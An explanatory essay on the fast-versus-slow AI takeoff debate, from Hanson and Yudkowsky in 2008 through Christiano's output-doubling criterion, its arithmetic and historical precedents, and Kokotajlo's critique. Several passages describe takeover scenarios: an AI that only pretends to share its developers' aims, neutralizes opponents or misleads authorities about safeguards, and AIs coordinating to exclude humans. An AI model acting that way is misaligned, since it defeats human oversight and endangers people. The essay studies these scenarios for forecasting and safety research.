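# Turning the Fast-versus-Slow AI Takeoff Dispute into Definitions and Bets

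## What do people disagree about when they argue over fast and slow AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having limited influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Since 2008, researchers who expect such a period have disagreed about what it would look like. Some picture a "fast" or "hard" takeoff, in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody else can control it, and the world looks fairly ordinary until shortly before. Others picture a "slow" or "soft" takeoff, in which increasingly capable AI spreads through the economy first, so the world has already changed a great deal by the time any machine is far beyond human ability. These common labels have caused a lot of confusion because the two pictures differ in more than speed, and some of the people involved don't consider speed the main difference.

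### The 2008 debate

The argument took its lasting form in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is a made-up sound effect for Yudkowsky's scenario, in which one AI system rapidly becomes too powerful for the rest of the world to control, typically by improving itself.

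Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented impact. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and estimated that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff mainly because of feedback. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, he compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If an investor holds a fixed sum in bonds and spends the interest, the total returns grow linearly, *y = mt*, where *m* is the rate of return and *t* is time. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, growth is exponential, *dy/dt = my*, because it is proportional to the amount already invested. Yudkowsky argued that human brains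 of roughly constant ability had so far been improving technology, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would be increasing its own ability to make improvements. He expected this process either to stall or to accelerate sharply, because moderate growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One commenter objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast from slow. That seems right about the equation, but Yudkowsky did not rely on it much. He doubted that any mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively, and made only the qualitative forecast "AI go FOOM".

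Feedback alone does not explain why one system should win, so Yudkowsky also relied on the difficulty of sharing gains between systems. AI programs of the time differed so much in design that they could hardly exchange what they had learned, let alone improvements to their code. He therefore expected the gains from self-improvement to stay within the system that produced them.

Hanson doubted that one project could improve itself until it overtook everyone else. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use its tools to build better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands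 of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Knowledge also leaks between competitors. He therefore expected many firms and many AIs to grow together.

Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the economy grow very quickly. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he estimated that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era, roughly 60 times faster. The earlier move from hunting to farming had sped up growth about 250 times. If machine intelligence set off another transition of the same kind, he wrote, output would eventually double every week to month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks, so his range is faster than these rounded figures imply.) If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution,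 output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Scott Alexander's later retelling, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, says Hanson expected a gradual process in which inventions build on one another over decades or centuries. That fairly describes how Hanson thought inventions accumulate, but it could easily lead readers to think he forecast slow growth.

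Yudkowsky cared less about how long takeoff would last than about whether one project would outrun everyone else. Near the end of the debate, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's view as an AI that rises from unimportance to world domination in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that his core argument did not need a week and would still hold for a foom of two years. Hanson answered that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky responded that this was still a *local* foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of.

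### Clock time, and the world before superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, meaning far beyond human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, gives the classes as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he modeled the growth of intelligence as the effort going into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He expected effort to rise and resistance to fall during takeoff.

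To sort a takeoff into one of these classes by calendar time, an observer must know when it started and ended, and both are hard to date. Machines reach human level at different times in different tasks. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. One observer might date the start to when AI matches an average office worker, and another to when it matches the best specialist in every field. Those dates might be years apart, which is longer than an entire fast takeoff. The end is even harder to date, because there is no agreed test for superintelligence and people may be unable to administer one. Kokotajlo remarks that the criteria for whether takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

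Writers also disagree about which durations deserve which name. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site where much of this argument took place, describes a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. A two-year takeoff is soft by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's, and Yudkowsky said it would still be enough for his argument for FOOM. Bostrom's classes don't cover a three-week takeoff.

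Elapsed time may also be the wrong quantity to measure. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, imagines a world in which the first human-level AIs are faithful simulations of people who share humanity's aims. A great deal of careful work might then get done in a few days, and people might stay in control throughout. The post suggests measuring takeoff by how much work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. One admittedly rough example is the number of safety papers published in between. A commenter pointed out that nobody knows how much work would be enough.

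Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, restated the dispute in a way that shaped most later attempts. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that the disagreement was mainly about what the world looks like before superintelligence exists. He expected somebody to build a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI first, because it is easier to build, and he thought this version would already have nearly as large an effect. Weaker AI would therefore have transformed the world before the final steps to superintelligence. His opponents expected weaker systems to be far less useful. The best argument he knew for their side was that chimpanzees are closely related to humans but have nothing like their power. He thought the comparison was weak because evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers would be selecting AI for exactly that.

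Christiano's focus on the decade before superintelligence is practical because people can keep records during that decade and check their predictions against them. Two people can agree entirely about what a superintelligence could do and still expect different things of the decade before it. Christiano attached a test to his claim, based on how quickly world output doubles.

### Three questions in one word

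Around 2020, people who argued for "slow takeoff" or "fast takeoff" often meant something quite different from what their listeners assumed. The difference became clear when a listener asked what exactly would count.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several questions. One is how concentrated the change is, meaning whether a single project pulls away from the rest of the world or many advance together. Another is how long it takes. A third is how far it departs from trend, meaning whether someone extrapolating from earlier progress would have predicted it. Researchers call a large departure from trend a discontinuity. Christiano opens by describing "fast takeoff" as a breakthrough within a small group, which covers concentration and abruptness but not duration. Alexander separates duration from trend in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* by pointing to Mount Everest, whose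 face is continuous but very steep. He was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. People had been calling such forecasts "slow".

People can call the same takeoff fast or slow, depending on what they mean by "fast". Suppose that AI systems do 5% of the world's paid work in some year, then 10% the next year, then 20%, 40% and 80%. Suppose also that the share had doubled every year for the previous ten years, and that a dozen companies in several countries supply the systems, none with more than a tenth of the market. Someone who takes "fast" to mean that one project pulls far ahead of the others will call this takeoff slow. So will someone who takes it to mean a break in the trend, because the share kept doubling every year as before. But a government trying to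 rewrite its tax and employment law during the four-year rise from 5% to 80% would call it very fast.

If one company controlled all the systems and every yearly figure stayed the same, that company alone would have the power to outpace the rest of the world, which is much of what Yudkowsky feared. Yet the takeoff would be no shorter and no harder to extrapolate.

### Making a vague claim checkable

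After choosing one of these questions, people still have to turn their answer into a claim that could be proved wrong. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether the bakery on their corner is "in trouble". The phrase is too vague for either of them to lose the argument, so they ask instead whether the queue at nine o'clock on Saturdays in March will average fewer than ten people. Restating a vague claim so that an observation could show it true or false is called operationalization. The queue is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what they care about, which is whether the bakery survives. They also need resolution criteria, the written rules for which observation decides the matter. For example, they have to agree whether customers already inside the shop count as part of the queue, and what happens if the bakery is shut one Saturday.

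In March the queues are long, and the pessimist pays up. She still thinks the bakery will fail, because she is worried about its lease, which runs out in June. Whether the landlord will renew it is her crux, meaning a claim that would change her overall view if she changed her mind about it. The neighbours wrote a clear question and settled it honestly, but it didn't help her because it wasn't about the lease.

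The probabilities from 2008 had the opposite defect. They concerned an event close to the heart of the dispute, a single AI rising suddenly to overwhelming power, but nobody defined "suddenly" or set a date by which the event had to happen. Waiting for the outcome would not have taught much either. Suppose Hanson gave the event 1% and Yudkowsky 10%. If it never happens, the evidence favours Hanson by only 1.1 to 1 (99% against 90%). If it does happen, the evidence favours Yudkowsky by 10 to 1, but by then people may have more urgent concerns than settling the argument. This is why people look for claims about the years beforehand. Such claims are hard to find. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for bets in 2021 and found very little to bet on.

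### Why the answer matters for safety

People who work on AI safety care about takeoff because it affects what preparation can achieve. The most obvious issue is how much time people would have to react. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because humanity could coordinate and solve the alignment problem while it was happening. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that nobody can count on having that time. He drew a comparison with a nuclear accident, in which the output of a mass of plutonium can double in a tenth of a second even if each neutron produces only 1.0006 new ones on average.

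How much warning people get depends more on how AI's effects build up than on the date when dangerous AI arrives. If AI causes obvious upheaval well before it becomes uncontrollable, governments and laboratories will have had reasons to act that everyone can see, whereas they will have had only arguments to go on if the dangerous system appears in a year that otherwise looks ordinary.

Hanson pointed out that anyone who fears a single dominant winner should want things that keep competitors close, such as shared standards and leaks of information. Someone who fears dangerous AI in many hands would want fewer leaks. Yudkowsky did not find a widely shared takeoff reassuring, because he expected a population of advanced AIs to have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal systems.

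The disagreement most relevant to research is over whether researchers can learn about later AI systems from earlier ones. If each generation resembles the last, they can find failures in weaker systems, fix them, and carry the methods forward. But if some threshold separates the weak systems from the dangerous one, methods that passed every earlier test may fail on the dangerous one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall but is not unambiguously safer, partly because researchers would be working amid massive economic and technological change.

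## How does the output-doubling definition of slow takeoff work?

Under Christiano's 2018 definition, takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. World output, or gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Christiano added in brackets that the world should likewise see an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

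Output that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year on average. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year rather than 25%, because each year's growth builds on the last. An eight-year doubling needs about 9%, a two-year doubling about 41%, and a one-year doubling 100%. So slow takeoff means, roughly, that the world economy averages at least 19% growth for four years before it enters a year of 100% growth.

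Christiano chose output because he expected incredibly powerful AI to make it grow much faster. He also thought it a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. He expected very powerful AI to come first, bringing growth of, say, 50% a year where incredibly powerful AI would bring 100%. He guessed that years would separate the two, not months or decades.

At these growth rates, the intermediate stage has to last about a year and a half for output to double within four years. Two years at 50% multiply output by 2.25, so any four-year interval that contains them counts as a doubling. Three ordinary years at 3% followed by one year at 50% multiply output by only 1.64.

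In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares AI progress to evolution, though he calls the comparison forced. About seven million years of evolution separate chimpanzees and humans, out of some 500 million since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, so AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so a takeoff on that schedule would be fast.

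The definition has been widely adopted, as Kokotajlo notes in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a post that objects to using output at all. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question based on the definition.

### The two intervals must not overlap

Suppose output stays flat for three years and then doubles in the fourth, so that the annual figures are 100, 100, 100, 100, 200. Output has doubled over four years, and that four-year interval began three years before the one-year doubling. If the four-year doubling only had to start first, this economy would count as a slow takeoff, even though all of its growth came in the last year.

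The same reasoning applies whenever output never falls. If output doubles in one year, it also at least doubles over the four-year interval ending at the same moment, because it didn't fall during the first three years. On this reading, no takeoff could be fast. One early reader of Christiano's essay said he had first thought the criterion was true by definition for this reason, then guessed that Christiano meant the two intervals to be separate.

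The test can fail only if we read it as requiring the four-year doubling to end before the first one-year doubling starts. Later users adopted this reading, including Kokotajlo, whose restatement specifies the *start* of the one-year doubling.

### Two smooth paths with opposite verdicts

The table follows two invented economies that each start with an output of 100. In the first, the growth rate doubles every year. In the second, it stays at 3% for two years and then triples every year.

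| Year | First path: growth | First path: output | Second path: growth | Second path: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 | 9% | 116 |
| 4 | 24% | 152 | 27% | 147 |
| 5 | 48% | 224 | 81% | 266 |
| 6 | 96% | 440 | 243% | 912 |
| 7 | 192% | 1,284 | | |

Output on the first path almost doubles in year 6. If the growth rate is constant within each year, the first one-year interval with a full doubling starts a little under three weeks into year 6 and ends at the same point in year 7. Output multiplies by about 2.2 in the four years before that interval starts, so takeoff on this path is slow.

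On the second path, the first one-year doubling starts about eight weeks into year 5. Output grows by a factor of only about 1.6 in the preceding four years, so takeoff is fast.

Both paths are smooth, and an observer who had noticed the pattern by year 4 could have extrapolated either one to the end. They differ in how quickly growth accelerates. A takeoff can therefore be fast in Christiano's sense without a discontinuity, and someone who expects smooth progress in AI may still expect a fast takeoff.

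The second verdict also depends on whether a one-year interval may start on any date or must be a calendar year, which anyone drawing up a bet would have to settle. If only whole calendar years count, the first doubling on the second path comes in year 6, when output grows 243%. Output multiplies by about 2.6 over the four calendar years before that, so the same economy now counts as a slow takeoff. The first path is slow by either method, and its four-year multiple rises from 2.2 to 4.0 when only calendar years count. In a shorter statement of the criterion, Christiano wrote of "any 1 year interval", which suggests that intervals may start on any date. But statistical agencies usually report growth by calendar year, so somebody would have to interpolate to measure such intervals.

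The main test and its companion can also give different results. Suppose growth on the first path had been 3% in all the years before the table begins. The first two-year doubling would then start about ten weeks into year 4, and output would have multiplied by only about 1.5 in the preceding eight years. The path would therefore pass the four-and-one test but fail the eight-and-two test. Christiano introduced the companion test with the word "similarly", so he presumably meant it to illustrate the same idea at another scale. As written, though, it is a separate prediction, and a more demanding one for an economy that starts from 3% growth.

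### How fast AI would have to grow

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes a related point about AI itself, that total output could seem to take off suddenly even if technological progress were gradual throughout. If the part of the economy driven by AI starts tiny and grows steadily, it hardly affects total output until it is about as large as the rest of the economy, and soon afterwards it dominates.

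A reply to the post, evidently from Christiano, tests this with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the total starts when AI output equals human output. If each is one unit, the total is two, and a year later three units of AI output and one of human output make four.

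Four years before that doubling starts, AI output is 1/81 of its size when the doubling starts. If human output stayed flat, total output would rise from about 1.01 to 2 in those four years, just short of a doubling. If human output grows at an ordinary 3% a year, the total multiplies by about 2.2, so takeoff only narrowly meets the definition of slow.

If AI output instead quadruples every year, the one-year doubling starts earlier, when AI output is only about half of human output. Total output multiplies by only about 1.7 in the preceding four years, even with 3% growth in the human part. That is less than a doubling, so takeoff is fast. In this model, then, whether takeoff is fast or slow depends on whether AI output multiplies by more or less than about three each year.

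The reply estimates that AI's economic output was then growing faster than that, but gives several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the model implies. The most important is complementarity, meaning that people and AI working together may produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. AI that handles short tasks well and long ones badly is useful mainly alongside people, which makes its early contribution larger. The reply gives perhaps a 30% chance that this kind of complementarity alone would be enough for a clearly slow takeoff. Another reason is that computers and other capital would take time to build. But a far larger share of AI systems than of people might work on AI research, which would speed up AI progress while AI output was still small compared with human output.

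All this raised the probability of a fast takeoff given in the reply from 30% to between 40% and 50%. But almost all of that probability was for scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow, and the probability of a much more abrupt takeoff had kept falling, to below 10%.

That combination is awkward for a yes-or-no test. If output multiplies by 1.9 over four years before the first one-year doubling, takeoff is fast; if it multiplies by 2.1, takeoff is slow, though people living through it would hardly notice the difference. A forecaster could move from 30% to 50% on "fast takeoff" while becoming *less* convinced of anything resembling FOOM. Forecasting the multiple itself would avoid this by distinguishing 1.9 from 1.15, which is roughly what four years of ordinary growth produce.

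### When output never doubles in a year

Christiano's criterion also assumes that output will at some point double within a single year. Alexander describes the claim as conditional on the idea of a transformative AI revolution being right.

World output may never double within a single year. AI could raise growth to 6% and no further, in which case output would never double within four years either. Growth could also level off at 30%, so that output doubles in less than three years but never in one. Most people would probably want to call this a slow takeoff, and the definition can perhaps be read to include it, but a careful forecaster would write the case into the resolution criteria. The possibilities to which Christiano gave roughly 10–20% included a future with no runaway growth and one in which a single dominant power halts growth before output has ever doubled in four years.

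A harder problem is that the definition may not cover the outcome Yudkowsky mainly expected. In a chat log published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he objected to the idea that his side expected growth of 3,000% a year. He expected growth to stay at around 5% until everybody died within seconds, and he complained that Christiano's essay had not engaged with that view. No statistical office would record a one-year doubling in that world. Yudkowsky would accept the criterion if an AI that consumed the solar system within days counted as doubling world output. On those terms, he was very confident that no four-year doubling would come first.

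The scenario that most worries one side of the dispute is the clearest possible fast takeoff if production by machines still counts as output when no people are left. Otherwise, it is no takeoff at all. Alexander counts it, referring to GDP "as measured by AIs", so the scenario is a fast takeoff on his reading, though no one would be left to collect on a bet.

### Has the world economy ever done this before?

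Christiano once said he set his threshold, roughly, to be more abrupt than any plausible historical precedent. If that were right, forecasting a fast takeoff would mean predicting something that has never happened.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), with Kokotajlo as corresponding author, applied the criterion to past world output at every scale. For each doubling in *n* years, it checked whether a doubling in 4*n* years or less had finished before that one began. The output estimates came from Wikipedia, which took most of them from a series by the economist J. Bradford DeLong that goes back to one million BC.

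The search found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The second case rests on an extrapolation because the records are sparse. Towards the end of the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and at that pace the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. Farming began around 9000 BC, so both cases coincide with the spread of agriculture.

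A third candidate, the 300 years after 1300, fails on a technicality. Output doubled in that period and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before it, but an earlier doubling within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 disqualifies the candidate. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. It was a roughly 60-fold acceleration by Hanson's figures, but output went through enough intermediate doublings for it to count as slow. The criterion compares each doubling with the ones before it and does not measure the total size of a transformation.

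The two exceptions are weak evidence. Early in the series, the output estimates are mostly population estimates multiplied by a roughly constant output per person, and nobody measured either. The gaps between data points are also as long as the intervals that the test compares. If, for example, all the growth between 10,000 and 4000 BC took place after 8000 BC, output would have doubled in 4,000 years before the 1,000-year doubling began. The first exception would then disappear, and the second would become more extreme. Since May 2020, AI Impacts has also carried a note that the spreadsheet behind the comparison is "temporarily wrong".

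Even the choice of data series matters. In a discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, two people disagreed about whether 0.14% annual growth was high compared with earlier history, with one using population figures and the other using output figures.

When a commenter pointed him to the AI Impacts result, Christiano accepted that he was wrong to call his threshold unprecedented. He was sceptical of the numbers and suspected that later revisions would make the ancient accelerations less sharp, but he thought a factor of four would still not look especially wild. He now compared a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up about 10,000 times. That seems fair, because the data are too weak to establish that a fast takeoff has happened before, but they do undermine any argument that one is impossible because it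 has never happened.

### Where the world economy stands now

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that world output grew by 3.5% in 2025 and forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*. At 3.1% a year, output grows by about 13% in four years and doubles in about 23. To double in four years, output would have to grow by about 19% a year, which is six times the 3.1% rate. To double in one year, it would have to grow by 100%, which is 32 times the 3.1% rate.

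AI already affects these figures, but its effect is tiny compared with either threshold. In July, the IMF forecast 3.0% global growth for 2026. The forecast has since risen slightly, which Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) attributes largely to spending on AI infrastructure. That spending also helped offset an oil shock caused by war in the Middle East.

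People who accept Christiano's wording have disagreed about how it applies to the present. In late 2024, a commentator on Twitter quoted the criterion to explain "takeoff speeds" to machine-learning researchers, and added that the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff. Another participant in the discussion that followed used the stock-market value of the chip maker Nvidia as a very loose proxy for AI's contribution to wealth, and put the world almost exactly on the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, but conceded that the metric was wrong.

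In a 2025 forum exchange, two participants disagreed about whether takeoff had started at all. One saw no four-year doubling and no discernible effect of AI on world output, and concluded that takeoff in Christiano's sense had yet to begin. The other replied that it had begun, but under conditions that earlier models had not anticipated: AI systems were already better than most people at some things and were speeding up work in programming and mathematics, but were still poor at other things. The first participant answered that if takeoff had begun, it had begun in a world that AI had not yet transformed, and Christiano would call that fast.

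The two were partly talking past each other, because the criterion specifies only the order of two later events, not when takeoff starts. Growth of 3% fits both paths in the table equally well, since they are identical in year 1 and differ by only three percentage points in years 2 and 3. Anyone who says that a slow takeoff is under way is therefore forecasting the rest of the curve. No one could confirm a slow takeoff until output had doubled, or a fast one until a year of 100% growth had passed.

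Kokotajlo, also writing in late 2024, forecast a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, and thought recent progress had made this more likely by bringing superintelligence closer. He reasoned that output would double in a year or less once superintelligence existed, so a slow takeoff would require weaker systems to spread through the economy and double its output first. If superintelligence was only a few years away, he thought, they would not have time.

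If the first one-year doubling of output starts in January 2030, takeoff would be slow only if output doubled over the four years from 2026 to 2029. The IMF forecasts total growth of less than 7% over 2026 and 2027, so growth would have to average about 37% a year in 2028 and 2029. If the one-year doubling starts in January 2036 instead, growth could stay near 3% a year until the end of 2031 and takeoff would still be slow, as long as growth then averaged 19% a year for four years.

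## What does world output miss about the dispute?

Critics of the output-doubling definition mostly accept its arithmetic but object to using output as the measure. People might lose control of AI while the world economy was still growing at 3% a year, with no warning in the growth figures. The figures can also make steady AI progress look like a sudden jump, or hide much of it.

### Losing control before growth accelerates

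Kokotajlo set out the first objection in 2020, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point might come when a dangerous system goes into use, when its training ends, or years earlier if weaker AI has already set things on a bad course. He thought people were more likely to lose influence gradually than on a single decisive day.

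Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities, and each would follow the abilities it requires after its own delay. Suppose AI able to do most office work appears in January 2030, and firms need five years to adopt it widely enough to lift world growth. Suppose also that AI able to outmanoeuvre governments appears in January 2032 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in January 2033, two years before growth picks up, even though the economically useful AI came first. If outmanoeuvring governments takes four years instead, growth picks up a year before the point of no return. Kokotajlo concluded that anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

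Kokotajlo had several reasons to think politics might move faster than the economy. Automating much of the world's work requires AI that costs less than human workers, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to steer a political faction. Raising world growth means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. An AI with bad aims might not have to conquer anything. If its only opponents are a small group of safety researchers, it could win by helping persuade the authorities that the existing safeguards work, which plenty of respected people would probably be saying anyway. Kokotajlo also imagined superpowers in a cold war withholding their best AI from the wider economy.

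These scenarios show that humans could lose control before growth accelerates, but not that they probably would, because somebody could write an equally long list of ways for growth to accelerate first. Kokotajlo called his arguments inconclusive and allowed that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. He was firmer in a later review of his own post, saying he thought the point of no return would probably come first and that most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios of that kind.

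According to the same review, Christiano replied that he still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI products would have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could put a system to work and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better system existed. In the example above, if firms needed one year instead of five, growth would pick up in January 2031, a year before anyone had built the AI that could outmanoeuvre governments. Kokotajlo found the point helpful, but neither man changed his mind. Christiano's answer seems strongest for software, which firms can replace quickly, and weakest for anything that needs a new factory or a licence.

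### European conquest and world growth

Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thought the rest of the world had by then passed its own point of no return, since it could do little to stop European domination. Yet world output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth did not really take off until around 1850. Christiano had once described slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. If so, Kokotajlo argued, people should expect upheavals as large as the colonial conquests before growth noticeably changes.

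A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, above all in the leading countries. The UK's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% a year between 1700 and 1820. World population growth also doubled, from 0.09% a year before 1500 to 0.18% between 1500 and 1700. In the commenter's modern equivalent, US output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in seven. A cautious observer would admit that something had changed only at the end of those seven years, after a good deal of upheaval.

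Kokotajlo answered that he had picked 1700 because the acceleration first became clear then, after the point of no return had already passed. But he conceded that the history supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth would presumably speed up there first. That measure would show an acceleration sooner, but it would not help if the point of no return came before growth changed anywhere.

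### Five conditions in place of one statistic

Kokotajlo proposed that a takeoff counts as slower the more fully it meets five conditions during the "crucial period". He used this term for the time leading up to the first major point of no return that AI might cause.

- Warning shots: smaller failures of AI alignment come before the catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
- Varied systems: the AI systems that matter differ from one another, and are not all adjusted copies of one model.
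- Risk awareness: many more people are much more worried about AI.
- Many actors: progress is spread over many projects.
- General upheaval: important things are happening fast, and new technology has made the strategic situation different from what people expected.

He thought these conditions probably went together with a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, but not very reliably. He described two scenarios in which the definitions give different results.

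In the first scenario, new AI takes several years to spread through the economy. Weaker systems are already very profitable, many different projects compete, and a series of warning shots has alarmed everyone. Somebody then builds a powerful AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and it neutralizes its opponents before economic growth has changed. Research soon accelerates so sharply that world growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of growth near 30%. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's conditions but fast by Christiano's criterion.

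In the second, a government works with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centres. They build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking. It is clever enough to neutralize its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. But the AI is too expensive to transform the economy, and it needs time to obtain more computing power and get round the restrictions on it. World output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion, even though people had little chance to see the danger coming.

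Kokotajlo admitted that his definition lacks precise resolution criteria. He would rather work hard to sharpen a definition that captures what matters than adopt a precise one that doesn't. But the imprecision makes bets hard to settle. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that the world was in some sense "freaking out" about Covid while drug regulators moved at a leisurely pace. A judge of "risk awareness" could decide such a case either way, depending on whether alarm without action counts. Kokotajlo also gave no weights for his five conditions, so a judge would not know how to rule on a world that met three and failed two. He thought it an advantage that his definition makes people ask about such mixtures. The crucial period is even harder to use in a bet, because it ends with an event that people might recognize only years later, if at all.

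Commenters also convinced Kokotajlo that the list was incomplete. One suggested adding how well the parties cooperate, and asked about the share prices of AI companies. Kokotajlo thought share prices were a much better metric than world output, though still not a great one.

### Growth that stays on trend until the end

Yudkowsky also expected no warning from economic growth, mainly because of regulation and slow adoption. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it. Governments could double output by opening their borders and letting people build houses, he said, but they forbid both and would forbid AI from building houses too. The company whose AI ended the world might well have the technology for a true self-driving car but still be a few years away from regulatory approval. On this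 view, growth stays near its trend until some AI is powerful enough to bypass governments altogether.

Christiano's criterion puts Yudkowsky in the "fast" camp if an AI takeover counts as output, but the label describes his view badly because his growth forecast depends on how governments behave as well as on how AI improves. Someone could share his whole theory of AI, expect more permissive governments, and forecast a four-year doubling.

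A four-year doubling of world output would not have changed Yudkowsky's mind. He imagined a company using language models to persuade voters to accept open borders and more housing, which doubles world output in four years. Somebody then builds an AI that kills everyone. This takeoff would count as slow by the criterion, and Yudkowsky's comment was "so what".

Christiano granted that some places would refuse to build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors or power lines, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Much of this has little to do with housing or medicine. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world already rejects open borders, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes. Christiano did accept a narrower version of the argument. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people declined to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated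 to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Both men thought that people could hold back an effect of AI until it arrived all at once, but they disagreed about how likely this was.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky had a second reason to expect little warning. Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. With a factor of 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, which is only 0.2% higher, they grow to about 22 billion.

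The analogy does show that a small change in design can change the result enormously. Yudkowsky noted that an almost critical pile preceded the first critical one by only about an hour, and earlier experiments had produced little net power. Anyone judging progress by sales of electricity would have had no reason to expect the first critical pile. The claim that a slightly worse version will come first therefore doesn't imply that a slightly smaller effect will come first, let alone years earlier.

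But the arithmetic doesn't show whether AI research has a threshold like this, or how fast progress would be beyond it. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. That takes about a minute in a pile, where an average generation lasts roughly a tenth of a second because some neutrons emerge late. If a generation were a month-long training run for a new AI system, one doubling would take 58 years. Christiano similarly argued that if some system could foom in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have gone first. Yudkowsky expected projects to cross the slow region too quickly for this to happen, for example because a company gives a promising prototype 100 times more computing power.

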